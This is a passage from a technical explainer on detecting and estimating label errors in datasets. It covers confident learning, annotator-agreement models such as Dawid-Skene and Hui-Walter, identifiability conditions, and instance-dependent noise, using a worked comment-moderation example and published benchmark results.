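| 2 | toxic | 0.80 | 0.20 | toxic |
| 3 | toxic | 0.70 | 0.30 | toxic |
| 4 | toxic | 0.20 | 0.80 | harmless |
| 5 | harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 | harmless |
| 6 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.90 | harmless |
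| 7 | harmless | 0.10 | 0.90 | harmless |
| 8 | harmless | 0.15 | 0.85 | harmless |
| 9 | harmless | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
| 10 | harmless | 0.85 | 0.15 | toxic |

The threshold for toxic is the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20, which is 0.65. The threshold for harmless is the average of the last six entries in the "predicted harmless" column, which is 0.70. Comment 9 reaches neither threshold, so it is not counted. A simpler method that flags every disagreement between label and prediction would have flagged it.

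| | Count | Scaled count | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled toxic, presumed toxic | 3 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Labeled toxic, presumed harmless | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Labeled harmless, presumed toxic | 1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Labeled harmless, presumed harmless | 4 | 4.8 | 0.48 |

Scaling changes only the comments labeled harmless, because the method counted five of those six. It treats comment 9 as if it had the same mix of true classes as the other five. The estimated prior is 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42 for toxic and 0.58 for harmless, and the estimated error rate is 0.10 + 0.12 = 22%. Dividing by the prior gives the noise matrix:

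| | Label: toxic | Label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 0.30/0.42 = 0.71 | 0.12/0.42 = 0.29 |
| Truly harmless | 0.10/0.58 = 0.17 | 0.48/0.58 = 0.83 |

Comments 4 and 10 are the suspected errors. Another method ranks all items by margin (the predicted probability of the given label minus that of the most probable other label) and selects those with the lowest margins, up to the number of errors the joint distribution implies. Comments 10, 4 and 9 have margins of −0.70, −0.60 and −0.10, so with an estimate of 2.2 errors, this method also selects comments 10 and 4.

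The tie rule was not needed here. With two classes, the thresholds add up to more than 1 whenever the classifier gives comments labeled toxic a higher average probability of toxicity than the rest. No comment can then reach both thresholds, because its two probabilities add up to 1. With three classes, ties can occur. If the thresholds are 0.40 for spam and 0.45 for toxic, a comment with predictions of 0.42 for spam, 0.50 for toxic and 0.08 for harmless reaches both, and the method counts it as toxic.

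### When the count is exact

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct one under any of these sets of conditions:

| Errors in the predictions | What the predictions must look like | What T must look like |
|---|---|---|
| None ("ideal") | Every item of true class i has exactly row i of T as its prediction | Each diagonal entry is the largest in its row and its column |
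| Per class | All predictions for a given label differ from the ideal by the same factor and the same shift | Each diagonal entry is the largest in its column |
| Per example | Each prediction has its own random error, too small to carry it across the threshold | Each diagonal entry is the largest in its column |

A diagonal entry is the largest in its row if members of that class receive the correct label more often than any other label. It is the largest in its column if members of that class are more likely to receive its label than members of any other class are. The results for per-class and per-example errors also assume no ties, and the per-example result holds only approximately in a finite dataset.

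The moderators from the first section, who miss 30% of toxic comments and flag 10% of harmless ones, show why this works. Of their 2,200 toxic labels, 1,400 are correct and 800 are wrong. Ideal predictions give every truly toxic comment a 0.7 probability of a toxic label and every truly harmless one 0.1. The threshold for toxic is then (1,400 × 0.7 + 800 × 0.1)/2,200 = 0.48, which is between 0.1 and 0.7. The threshold for harmless is 0.85, which is between 0.3 and 0.9. The count therefore recovers all 600 missed comments and all 800 wrong flags. In general, the threshold for a label is a weighted average of that label's column in T, so it cannot exceed the largest entry in the column.

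Per-class errors do no harm because the threshold moves with the predictions. Suppose the classifier halves every probability of toxicity, so truly toxic comments get 0.35 and harmless ones 0.05. The threshold falls from 0.48 to 0.24 and still separates them. But "harmless" is now the most probable label for every comment, so the simpler method of comparing each label with the most probable one would flag all 2,200 toxic labels.

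These conditions are hard for a classifier trained on the noisy labels to meet. Even if it estimates the noisy posterior perfectly, it meets the ideal condition only if every item is an anchor point, because any other item's noisy posterior mixes several rows of T. The classifier must also average out the annotators' mistakes. It can do this if the mistakes are random within each class, but if they follow a pattern in the features, it learns that pattern as part of the task.

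The per-example result allows predictions to vary, but its condition rules out any prediction on the wrong side of a threshold, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the moderation example, a truly harmless comment has an ideal prediction of 0.90 and the threshold is 0.85, which leaves a margin of only 0.05. Checking the condition for a particular dataset requires knowing the true labels.

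### Hard items and consistent mistakes

Suppose the website's 10,000 comments fall into six groups, and a classifier estimates the noisy posterior perfectly from their wording:

| Group | Comments | Truth | Noisy label | Predicted toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 2,000 | toxic | toxic | 0.80 |
| Banter between friends in the same words | 500 | harmless | harmless | 0.80 |
| Veiled threats | 200 | toxic | toxic | 0.50 |
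| Innocent remarks in similar words | 200 | harmless | harmless | 0.50 |
| Attacks in a dialect the moderators don't know | 300 | toxic | harmless | 0 |
| Everything else | 6,800 | harmless | harmless | 0 |

The moderators made 300 mistakes, all on the dialect attacks. The thresholds are 0.77 for toxic and 0.94 for harmless. The banter reaches the threshold for toxic, so the method counts all 500 of these comments as toxic comments that the moderators missed, and scaling raises the number to 513. No moderator marked any of the dialect attacks as toxic, so their predicted probability of being toxic is 0, and the method counts them as correctly labeled.

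The website would conclude that 5.1% of its labels are wrong and that moderators miss 19% of toxic comments. The true figures are 3% and 12%, and all 500 flagged labels are correct. More data of the same kind would not help, because the predictions are already perfect.

The two failures have different causes. The banter would mislead the method even if every label on the website were correct, because wording alone cannot distinguish it from insults. The anchor estimator has the same weakness. The dialect attacks violate the assumption of class-dependent noise, because the moderators mislabel all of them and no other toxic comments. The same could happen when raters compare chatbot answers. If all raters prefer the longer answer even when it is worse, the classifier learns to prefer it too, and the method never lists the mistaken judgements.

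Real data contain cases like the banter. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang ran the method on Amazon reviews with a simple classifier based on word fragments, and found most of the top suspected label errors reasonable, except for sarcastic reviews. The method flagged one critical review, "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", because its wording resembles praise.

### Tests with known errors

In their main experiments, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang changed 20%, 40% or 70% of the labels in CIFAR-10 according to randomly generated class-dependent matrices. With 20% noise, the method caught 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. It therefore flagged about a quarter of the dataset when a fifth was mislabeled. With 40% noise, 77% to 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

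With 40% noise, removing the flagged images before training raised a classifier's accuracy from about 60% to 87%. Removing every image whose label differed from the prediction raised it to 84%. With 70% noise, accuracy stayed below 42%.

The typical error in an entry of the joint distribution was about 0.004 at the two lower noise levels. That is about twice the average entry for a confusion, which is 0.002 when 20% noise is spread over 90 kinds of confusion. The method may therefore find the most common confusions and still estimate the rare ones poorly.

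Li and colleagues ran confident learning with a stronger, pretrained network on eleven noisy image datasets whose errors came from human annotators, web pages or artificial noise. On average, its estimate of the error rate was 93% of the true rate, and 85% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It did worse when the researchers changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to one similar class. In that test, 77% of the labels it flagged were wrong on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100.

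This noise is class-dependent, and the correct label remains the most common one, so T satisfies the theorems' conditions. But small prediction errors can still put items on the wrong side of the threshold. If every class loses 40% of its labels to one neighbor and gains as many from another, the threshold is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Ideal predictions for a class's label are 0.6 for its true members and 0.4 for items from the second neighbor, so an error of about 0.1 is enough.

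On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the method flagged 4.6% of the images. Li and colleagues count these as false alarms, though some may be real label errors.

### Audits with human checkers

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in the test sets of ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. They showed the flagged items to crowd workers, five per item, along with the given label and the one the classifier suggested. The workers could choose either label, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label alone.

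| Dataset | Content | Flagged items checked | Confirmed as errors | Majority for the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs | 275 | 20% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs | 2,235 | 26% | 14% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 2,360 | 19% | 9% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 54% | 26% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 2,500 | 75% | 42% |
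| 20news | forum posts | 93 | 88% | 24% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 55% | 13% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 30% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 90% | not given |

The average confirmation rate over the ten datasets was 51%. The last column shows how much this rate depends on the definition of an error. On IMDB, the workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 reviews counted as confirmed errors, so these reviews may be ambiguous rather than mislabeled. Some flagged labels were correct, including those of hard items one would expect from the theory, such as an image of a runway seen from inside an airplane, labeled "airplane".

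Some of the errors came from overlaps in the list of classes. In the ImageNet training set, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang found 645 images labeled "projectile" that the method estimated to be missiles, and 433 labeled "missile" that it estimated to be projectiles. The class "maillot" appears twice in ImageNet, and the method counted 417 images under one copy as belonging to the other. Large entries in the confident joint quickly reveal such overlaps, but relabeling the images would not resolve them.

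Consistent mistakes are harder to document, because finding them takes a review of labels that nobody suspects are wrong. Larson and Leach (2026) did such a review in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, using a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. They judged 11.8% of the test labels to be wrong. Confident learning estimated between 2% and 6%, and with its default settings it found fewer than a quarter of the errors.

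The reason may be that models learn to reproduce the wrong labels. In published results, the best model agrees with 98.8% of the original test labels, so if 11.8% of those labels are wrong, it must reproduce about nine in ten of the wrong ones. Part of the explanation is that 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, so predictions for them may not be truly out-of-sample. The dataset also came without category descriptions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, and some of the "errors" may be labels that consistently follow a different convention.

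A stronger classifier may make this problem worse. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller compared 34 networks on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a new label. NASNet, the best by the original labels, gave the original, wrong label for 20% of these images and the corrected one for 66%. The much smaller ResNet-18 gave the wrong label for 7% and the corrected one for 82%. The images and suggested corrections came from a related network, ResNet-50, so the comparison may favor ResNet-18.

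*Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which even strong systems built on confident learning gave very different results across datasets and types of noise. Tests with synthetic errors may also overstate how well error-finding tools work. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) evaluated other error-finding methods, for labels that mark objects in images, and found that they struggled with real errors. Earlier studies had tested them mainly on synthetic ones.

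### Flags as a ranking for human review

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, asked whether confident learning could replace human judgements of which images are uncertain. They used CIFAR-10H, which records how people labeled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their uncertainty score is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was as popular as the official one, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label.

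Flagged images scored somewhat higher than the rest, but more than 30% of them scored 0. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged images scored above 0.5, regardless of how many Zhang and Evans flagged. A clearly mislabeled image would also score above 0.5, so confusing ambiguity with error does not fully explain the low share.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller recommend using the method to decide which labels people should check first when they cannot check them all. On this view, a list with many false alarms is still useful, because it often reduced the number of items to check by as much as 90%. This is a good defense of the list but not of the estimated noise matrix, where false alarms count as errors unless someone removes them.

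Checking the list also doesn't uncover errors that are missing from it. In the moderation example, reviewers would clear the 500 friendly comments at the top and reach the 300 dialect attacks last, along with the most obviously harmless comments. To measure how many errors go unflagged, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had experts examine one flagged and one unflagged ImageNet image from nearly every class, for over a minute each. The experts found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. More than half of the errors in the unflagged images were cases where the image fit both its own label and another. Because 89% of images were unflagged, the estimated error rate for ImageNet rose from 6% to about 20%.

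## Estimating noise from repeated labels

With only one label per comment, the website can't rule out that its moderators never make mistakes. If two moderators label the same comment differently, at least one of them is wrong, provided that the comment has a single true label. Agreement is also informative if moderators err independently of one another given the true label (conditional independence). Their labels can then match more often than chance only because both depend on the true label, so the amount of agreement shows how closely the labels follow the truth. Moderators who share errors agree more often and will look more accurate than they are, as a later section discusses.

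### Recovering the error rates from three labels

Suppose three moderators with the same error rates label every comment, and 60% of the comments are truly toxic. Each moderator marks a toxic comment as toxic with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.2. The chances that one, two or three labels are all "toxic" are

- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62
- 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.502
- 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.2³ = 0.4406

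Two independent labels would both be "toxic" with probability 0.62² = 0.384, so 0.502 is well above chance agreement. The website can count the three results in its data, but it has to estimate the 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 that produced them.

The two unknown rates are the roots of some quadratic equation z² = sz − q, where s is their sum and q their product. Multiplying by z gives z³ = sz² − qz. Both equations hold for each rate, so they also hold on average over all comments. The averages of z, z² and z³ are the observed 0.62, 0.502 and 0.4406, hence

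0.502 = 0.62s − q
0.4406 = 0.502s − 0.62q

The solution is s = 1.1 and q = 0.18. The equation z² − 1.1z + 0.18 = 0 has roots 0.9 and 0.2. The share of toxic comments, w, follows from 0.62 = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), which gives 60%. The method fails only if the moderators treat toxic and harmless comments alike or all comments belong to one class. In both cases, the labels are unrelated to each other.

Two labels would not have been enough. A comment can then get zero, one or two toxic marks, and because these three frequencies add up to 1, only two of them are free. There are three unknowns. A third label adds a fourth possible count, and with it a third free frequency. These three explanations agree on everything that two labels can show:

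| Truly toxic | Toxic comments marked toxic | Harmless comments marked toxic | One label toxic | Two labels toxic | Three labels toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.963 | 0.277 | 0.62 | 0.502 | 0.457 |
| 60% | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.62 | 0.502 | 0.441 |
| 70% | 0.844 | 0.096 | 0.62 | 0.502 | 0.422 |

Two labels per comment still limit the possible share of toxic comments to between 45% and 77%, assuming that moderators mark toxic comments as toxic more often than they do harmless ones.

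With three or more moderators, there are also at least as many free frequencies as unknowns when each moderator has different error rates. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) compares the 2R + 1 unknowns for R observers with the 2ᴿ − 1 free frequencies. Two observers give five unknowns and three frequencies, three give seven of each, and four give nine unknowns and fifteen frequencies.

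*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives formulas that show how the comparison between annotators works. Call the difference between an annotator's two rates the gap, δ. It is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in the example. The covariance of two annotators' labels is the probability that both say "toxic" minus what it would be if their labels were unrelated. Under conditional independence,

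covariance of annotators j and k = w(1 − w) × δⱼ × δₖ.

Suppose the covariances are 0.096 for moderators A and B, 0.048 for A and C, and 0.030 for B and C. A moderator's gap is the probability that they mark a toxic item as toxic minus the probability that they mark a non-toxic item as toxic. A's covariance with C is 1.6 times B's (0.048/0.030), so A's gap is also 1.6 times B's, however accurate C is. A third-order version of the covariance, computed from all three labels, gives w(1 − w), where w is the share of items that are toxic. If that is 0.24, the gaps for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, and each moderator's overall rate of toxic marks then determines their error rates.

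### The Dawid-Skene model

Annotators skip items, and observed label frequencies contain sampling error, so the exact equations rarely have a solution. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) instead finds the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. Its data were five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. In the Dawid-Skene model, each annotator r has a separate noise transition matrix T⁽ʳ⁾, which is the same for all items, and the annotators err independently given the true class. The shares wᵢ of the true classes are also unknown.

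If the true labels were known, estimating the matrices would be a matter of counting. If the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label. Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between the two:

1. Guess each item's true label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Compute the share of each class and, for each annotator, how often items of class i received label j. This is the M-step.
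3. Compute the probability that each item belongs to class i, which is proportional to wᵢ multiplied by the entries T⁽ʳ⁾ᵢⱼ for the labels j that its annotators gave. This is the E-step.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and continue until the estimates settle. A comment with an 87% probability of being toxic now counts as 0.87 of a toxic comment and 0.13 of a harmless one.

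In the worked example, 10,000 comments would on average include 4,406 with three toxic marks, 1,842 with two, 1,698 with one and 2,054 with none. Because the three moderators are equally accurate, EM gives them all the same estimates:

| | Truly toxic | Toxic comments marked toxic | Harmless comments marked toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From majority vote | 0.625 | 0.902 | 0.151 |
| After one more round | 0.621 | 0.891 | 0.176 |
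| After three more rounds | 0.613 | 0.893 | 0.187 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.200 |

Majority vote labels 416 harmless comments as toxic because two or three moderators wrongly flagged them, so it makes the moderators look more accurate than they are. EM, which Dawid and Skene call a "slow but sure" method, corrects this gradually.

EM improves the likelihood in each round, but it can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighborhood. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) address this with a better starting point. They divide the annotators into three groups, treat each group's average label as one annotator, and solve equations like those above. They prove that, with enough items and annotators, one round of EM from this start is about as accurate as any method can be. On five real datasets, the better start changed the error rate by at most about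 one percentage point. Switching from majority vote to Dawid-Skene with a majority-vote start made a larger difference. It reduced the error rate from 24% to 11% on bird images, from 27% to 16% on web search results, and by three to five points on the other three datasets.

Walter and Irwig give an example where the error rates themselves were of interest. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and at least one saw it in 179. The model estimates that 5.4% of the men had it and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of these cases. Treating the majority opinion as correct gives much lower miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%. The model's miss rates have standard errors of between 11 and 17 percentage points, because only about 90 men had the condition according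 to the model. Walter and Irwig note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors between two of the readers. They could not test this with the data, because they had already used seven frequencies to estimate seven unknowns.

### Two tests in two populations

Epidemiologists often have only two tests for a disease. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that a second population can replace the third test. Two tests give three free frequencies in each population, six in total. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: a false positive rate and a miss rate for each test, and the prevalence of the disease in each population. The two prevalences must differ, since otherwise both populations would have the same expected frequencies. A website could use the same method with two moderators and two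 forums, one more civil than the other. With a single moderator, adding forums would never help, because each one adds one frequency and one unknown.

Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

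This is reassuring about the miss rates, although the patients came from the same sanatorium study. Hui and Walter consider independent errors reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less convincing for two skin tests. The model also assumes that a test works equally well in schools and sanatoriums. In the moderation example, the same assumption would fail if toxic comments on the civil forum were subtler and therefore easier to miss.

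### More than two classes

With more classes, the unknowns can be impossible to estimate even when the free label frequencies outnumber them. Suppose moderators sort comments into spam, toxic and harmless but cannot tell spam from toxic, so both classes receive the same mix of labels. Three labels per comment give nine free frequencies for eight unknowns, but no number of labels could show how many comments are spam and how many are toxic.

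A condition that Joseph Kruskal published in 1977 rules out such cases. It uses the Kruskal rank of each annotator's matrix, which is the largest number n such that every set of n rows is linearly independent. A rank of at least 2 means that no two classes produce the same mix of labels. The highest possible rank is K, the number of classes, and it means that no class's mix is a weighted sum of the others', even with negative weights. If three annotators err independently and their ranks add up to at least 2K + 2, the labels determine all three matrices and the share of each class, but not which class is which.

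Three annotators with full scores always pass, because 3K is at least 2K + 2 whenever there are two or more classes. Liu and colleagues call a label informative if its matrix has the full score. In their theorem, three independent, informative labels from the same matrix are necessary and sufficient to identify that matrix. They state the theorem for a single item, and the next section examines that use.

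Kruskal's condition implies that three labels are sufficient. It doesn't imply that they are necessary, because a matrix that fails the condition may still be identifiable, so Liu and colleagues prove necessity with an example. If 70% of items are positive and both error rates are 20%, two labels have almost exactly the same joint distribution as when 80% of items are positive, the miss rate is 24.2% and the false positive rate is 7%. These figures are rounded, and nearby values give an exact match. Three labels are necessary in the sense that one or two do not suffice for every informative matrix. The Hui-Walter model needs only two because it adds an assumption about populations.

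Kruskal's condition also helps when different annotators answer different questions. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) applies it to labels from AI systems and points out that three yes-or-no labels cannot meet it for more than two classes. Each matrix scores at most 2, so the total is at most 6, while three classes require 8. With four classes, one of the three labels can be yes-or-no if the other two distinguish all four classes, since 2 + 4 + 4 equals the required 10.

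### Naming the classes

The quadratic equation has solutions 0.9 and 0.2, but it doesn't determine which is the rate for toxic comments. If 40% of the comments are toxic and moderators mark 20% of those and 90% of the harmless ones as toxic, the website will see the same distribution of labels as if 60% are toxic and moderators mark 90% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. Conditional independence is enough to separate the comments into two groups, but not to determine which group is toxic. With K classes, there are K! ways to match the classes to the groups.

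Resolving this ambiguity requires an assumption about competence, and some versions are weaker than others. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* requires only the sign of the gap δ for one annotator. Hui and Walter suggest assuming that the established test's error rates add up to less than 1. Zhang and colleagues require the correct label to be the most common one for every class within each of their three groups, which allows some annotators to be poor.

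These assumptions are easy to accept when there are two classes and the moderators are competent, but they are less safe with many classes. In the relabeled CIFAR-100, a rule that names each class after its most common label would misname some classes even if the estimated matrix were otherwise perfect.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, assume that annotators are right more than half the time on average. They suggest that this can also be justified by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. The assumption then holds automatically, but the moderators' misjudgements of attacks in an unfamiliar dialect would no longer count as errors.

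### Using neighbors as repeated labels

Many datasets have only one label per item. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, borrow the missing labels from similar items:

1. Use a neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers (its representation), and find the two other items with the most similar representations.
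2. Treat the labels of these three items as three labels of one item. Count how often each label, pair of labels and triple of labels occurs.
3. Search for the class shares w and the matrix T that come closest to reproducing these frequencies.

The equations that connect the frequencies to the unknowns, which Zhu and colleagues call consensus equations, are

P(j) = Σᵢ wᵢTᵢⱼ
P(j, k) = Σᵢ wᵢTᵢⱼTᵢₖ
P(j, k, l) = Σᵢ wᵢTᵢⱼTᵢₖTᵢₗ

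for all labels j, k and l. With two classes and j, k and l all "toxic", these are the sums that gave 0.62, 0.502 and 0.4406. Zhu and colleagues prove that the true T is the only solution if T is invertible, each class's correct label is its most common one, and the data are clusterable. Clusterability means that every item has the same true label as its two nearest neighbors. The method does not need to know what that label is, and unlike the anchor estimator it uses ordinary items as well as extreme ones. It also needs the three labels to be independent given the shared class, and T to be the same for all three items.

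Zhu and colleagues measured how often clusterability held, using the original CIFAR labels as the truth. They trained a network on labels with varying amounts of artificial noise and searched for neighbors in its representations:

| Wrong labels in the network's training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 84% |
| 40% | 80% | 68% |

So the assumption held almost perfectly when the network had learned from clean labels, which someone with a noise problem does not have.

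Violations tend to look like label noise. Suppose that in the worked example one triple in five consists of unrelated comments, so that about 14% of all triples mix the two classes. The equations then return 0.865 and 0.235 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, which makes both error rates 3.5 percentage points too high. Training the network on the noisy labels can instead make the estimated error rates too low, because a network that has memorized its labels may place items with the same wrong label close together. Their labels then agree even though they are wrong.

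A network trained on other data avoids that risk, but its quality still matters. Liu and colleagues ran this estimator on CIFAR-10 with 30% class-dependent noise, using three networks trained on CIFAR-100. The network trained without labels gave the best representations, with an error in T about three quarters lower than that from a network trained on slightly noisy labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by crowd workers, Zhu and colleagues report an error of 0.097, measured by summing the absolute errors in each row of T and averaging over the rows. This is a good result for a method that uses only one label per image.

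### How many labels each item needs

Given enough comments, three labels per comment can be enough to estimate the moderators' error rates, but the correct labels of many comments will remain uncertain. In the worked example, someone who knew the rates exactly would still misjudge 5.8% of the comments from three labels each. Adding comments improves the estimated matrices, but improving the decision about each comment requires more labels per comment. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on the errors in both the matrices and the decisions. In their bound for the matrices, the squared error in a row of an annotator's matrix is inversely proportional to the number of items of that class that the annotator has labeled.

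Karger and colleagues studied the number of labels per item for two classes, with each annotator j correct at a fixed rate pⱼ whatever the item or its class. They summarize a crowd's quality as q, the average of (2pⱼ − 1)². Annotators who guess at random contribute 0, and perfect ones contribute 1. To bring the share of wrongly decided items down to ε, the number of labels per item must grow as

(1/q) × log(1/ε).

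Their algorithm achieves this up to a constant factor, and no method can do better for the worst crowd of a given quality. If every annotator is right 80% of the time, q is 0.36. At 60% it is 0.04, so the same accuracy takes about nine times as many labels. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% only doubles the number of labels needed. Using earlier answers to choose the next question does not improve this growth rate when annotators come and go, because the website cannot return to the good ones.

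Each annotator must also label enough items to show how reliable they are. With ℓ labels per item and r items per annotator, Karger and colleagues found a threshold at (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² = 1. Below it, neither their algorithm nor EM did better than majority vote in their simulations. With five labels per item, annotators who are right 80% of the time need to label three items each to pass the threshold, but those who are right 60% of the time need to label 158.

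Above the threshold, modeling the annotators can help even with few labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Dawid-Skene can correct for this imbalance because it estimates the two error rates separately, while majority vote cannot. The simulated votes were independent, so these figures measure Dawid-Skene's advantage when its main assumption holds.

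The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that items fall into classes. *AGORA* (2026) considers AI judges that rate items on a scale and treats the quality behind the ratings as continuous. Dawid-Skene then has to treat each rating category as a separate true class, which leaves an error that does not disappear as the number of items grows. In this setting, the model may do no better than a plain average of the judges' scores.

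## Noise that varies from item to item: what can be identified

The Dawid-Skene model gives each moderator a single matrix for all comments, but in the relabeled CIFAR-10 images, some pictures of a class attracted far more errors than others. Under instance-dependent noise, every comment x has its own matrix T(x), which would show how often moderators err on sarcasm, say, or on a dialect they don't speak. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) describes why T(x) is harder to estimate. With K classes, class-dependent noise has K² unknown constants, while instance-dependent noise has K² unknown functions of the features, and an image can have 10,000 features or more.

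### One item, many explanations

Suppose a comment has a noisy posterior of 0.7 for toxic. Liu and colleagues give the first two of these explanations, and the other two fit equally well:

| Clean posterior | Chance of missing it if toxic, α(x) | Chance of flagging it if harmless, β(x) | Noisy posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (certainly toxic) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.7 |
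| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 (certainly harmless) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |

Under class-dependent noise, all comments share one noise matrix, so the mildest comment on the website sets an upper bound on β for all the others. When each comment has its own matrix, such bounds disappear, and a noisy posterior of 0.7 is compatible with any clean posterior from 0 to 1.

It doesn't help to require α(x) + β(x) < 1 for every comment, because all four rows of the table satisfy this condition.

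The third row is the error-free explanation from the first section, in which the noisy posterior is also the clean one. It fits any dataset with one label per item. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama show how this affects training, even when all items share one matrix. When a network and a matrix are trained together so that their product matches the noisy labels, the true clean posterior and the true matrix achieve the lowest possible loss, but so does a network that predicts the noisy labels, combined with the identity matrix, which leaves every label unchanged. A good fit to the noisy labels is therefore no evidence that the matrix is right.

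This gives a quick check for any assumption about T(x). If the assumption is consistent with every label being correct, whatever the labels are, then it is not enough on its own to detect noise from one label per item, and such data cannot show that the assumption is false.

The ambiguity also limits classifiers. *Label Noise* (2024) considers a share ε of items on which the noise drowns out the signal. In the worst case, a learner with only noisy labels can do no better than guess on these items, which adds (1 − 1/K)ε to its error rate when there are K classes. With two classes and 5% of comments affected, the error rate rises by 2.5 percentage points, however many comments the website collects.

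### Three labels of one item are a single draw

Liu and colleagues proved that three independent, informative labels identify the matrix of a single item, as mentioned in the last section. This assumes that the joint distribution of the three labels at that item is known, which for two classes means knowing eight probabilities. Three moderators who mark a comment toxic, toxic and harmless provide only one draw from this distribution.

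Asking 300 moderators about the same comment would not solve the problem. The comment is either toxic or harmless, so all 300 labels come from the same row of T(x). They might show that 70% of moderators call it toxic, but not whether that majority is right. This is why the version of the theorem that Liu and colleagues published in 2023 requires that at least two true classes be possible for the item.

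The draws must therefore come from different items with identical features. Liu and colleagues mention credit card applicants with the same age, salary range and education. On the website, 1,000 comments might consist only of the words "nice one", some sincere and some sarcastic, and the classifier might see only the text. Three moderators label each comment. If the number of toxic marks per comment has the same distribution as in the last section's worked example, the same equations give the share of these comments that are toxic and the moderators' two error rates on them.

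This works only if the moderators can read the rest of the thread. If they saw just the two words, their labels could not depend on whether a particular "nice one" was sarcastic, so the two rows of T(x) would be equal and the labels uninformative. The features must therefore leave out something that the annotators can see. They must also be coarse enough to recur, since most comments and photographs occur only once.

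*InstanT* (2023) concludes from the theorem that T(x) is identifiable given more than three labeled samples per class. But those samples are different items, and they carry information about T(x) only if the items share a matrix. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro require 2K − 1 labels per item for K classes, which is three for two classes and 19 for ten. Liu and colleagues need fewer because they assume that the rows of T(x) are linearly independent, which excludes the hardest cases. Both requirements are for the number of labels per draw, and estimating a distribution takes many draws.

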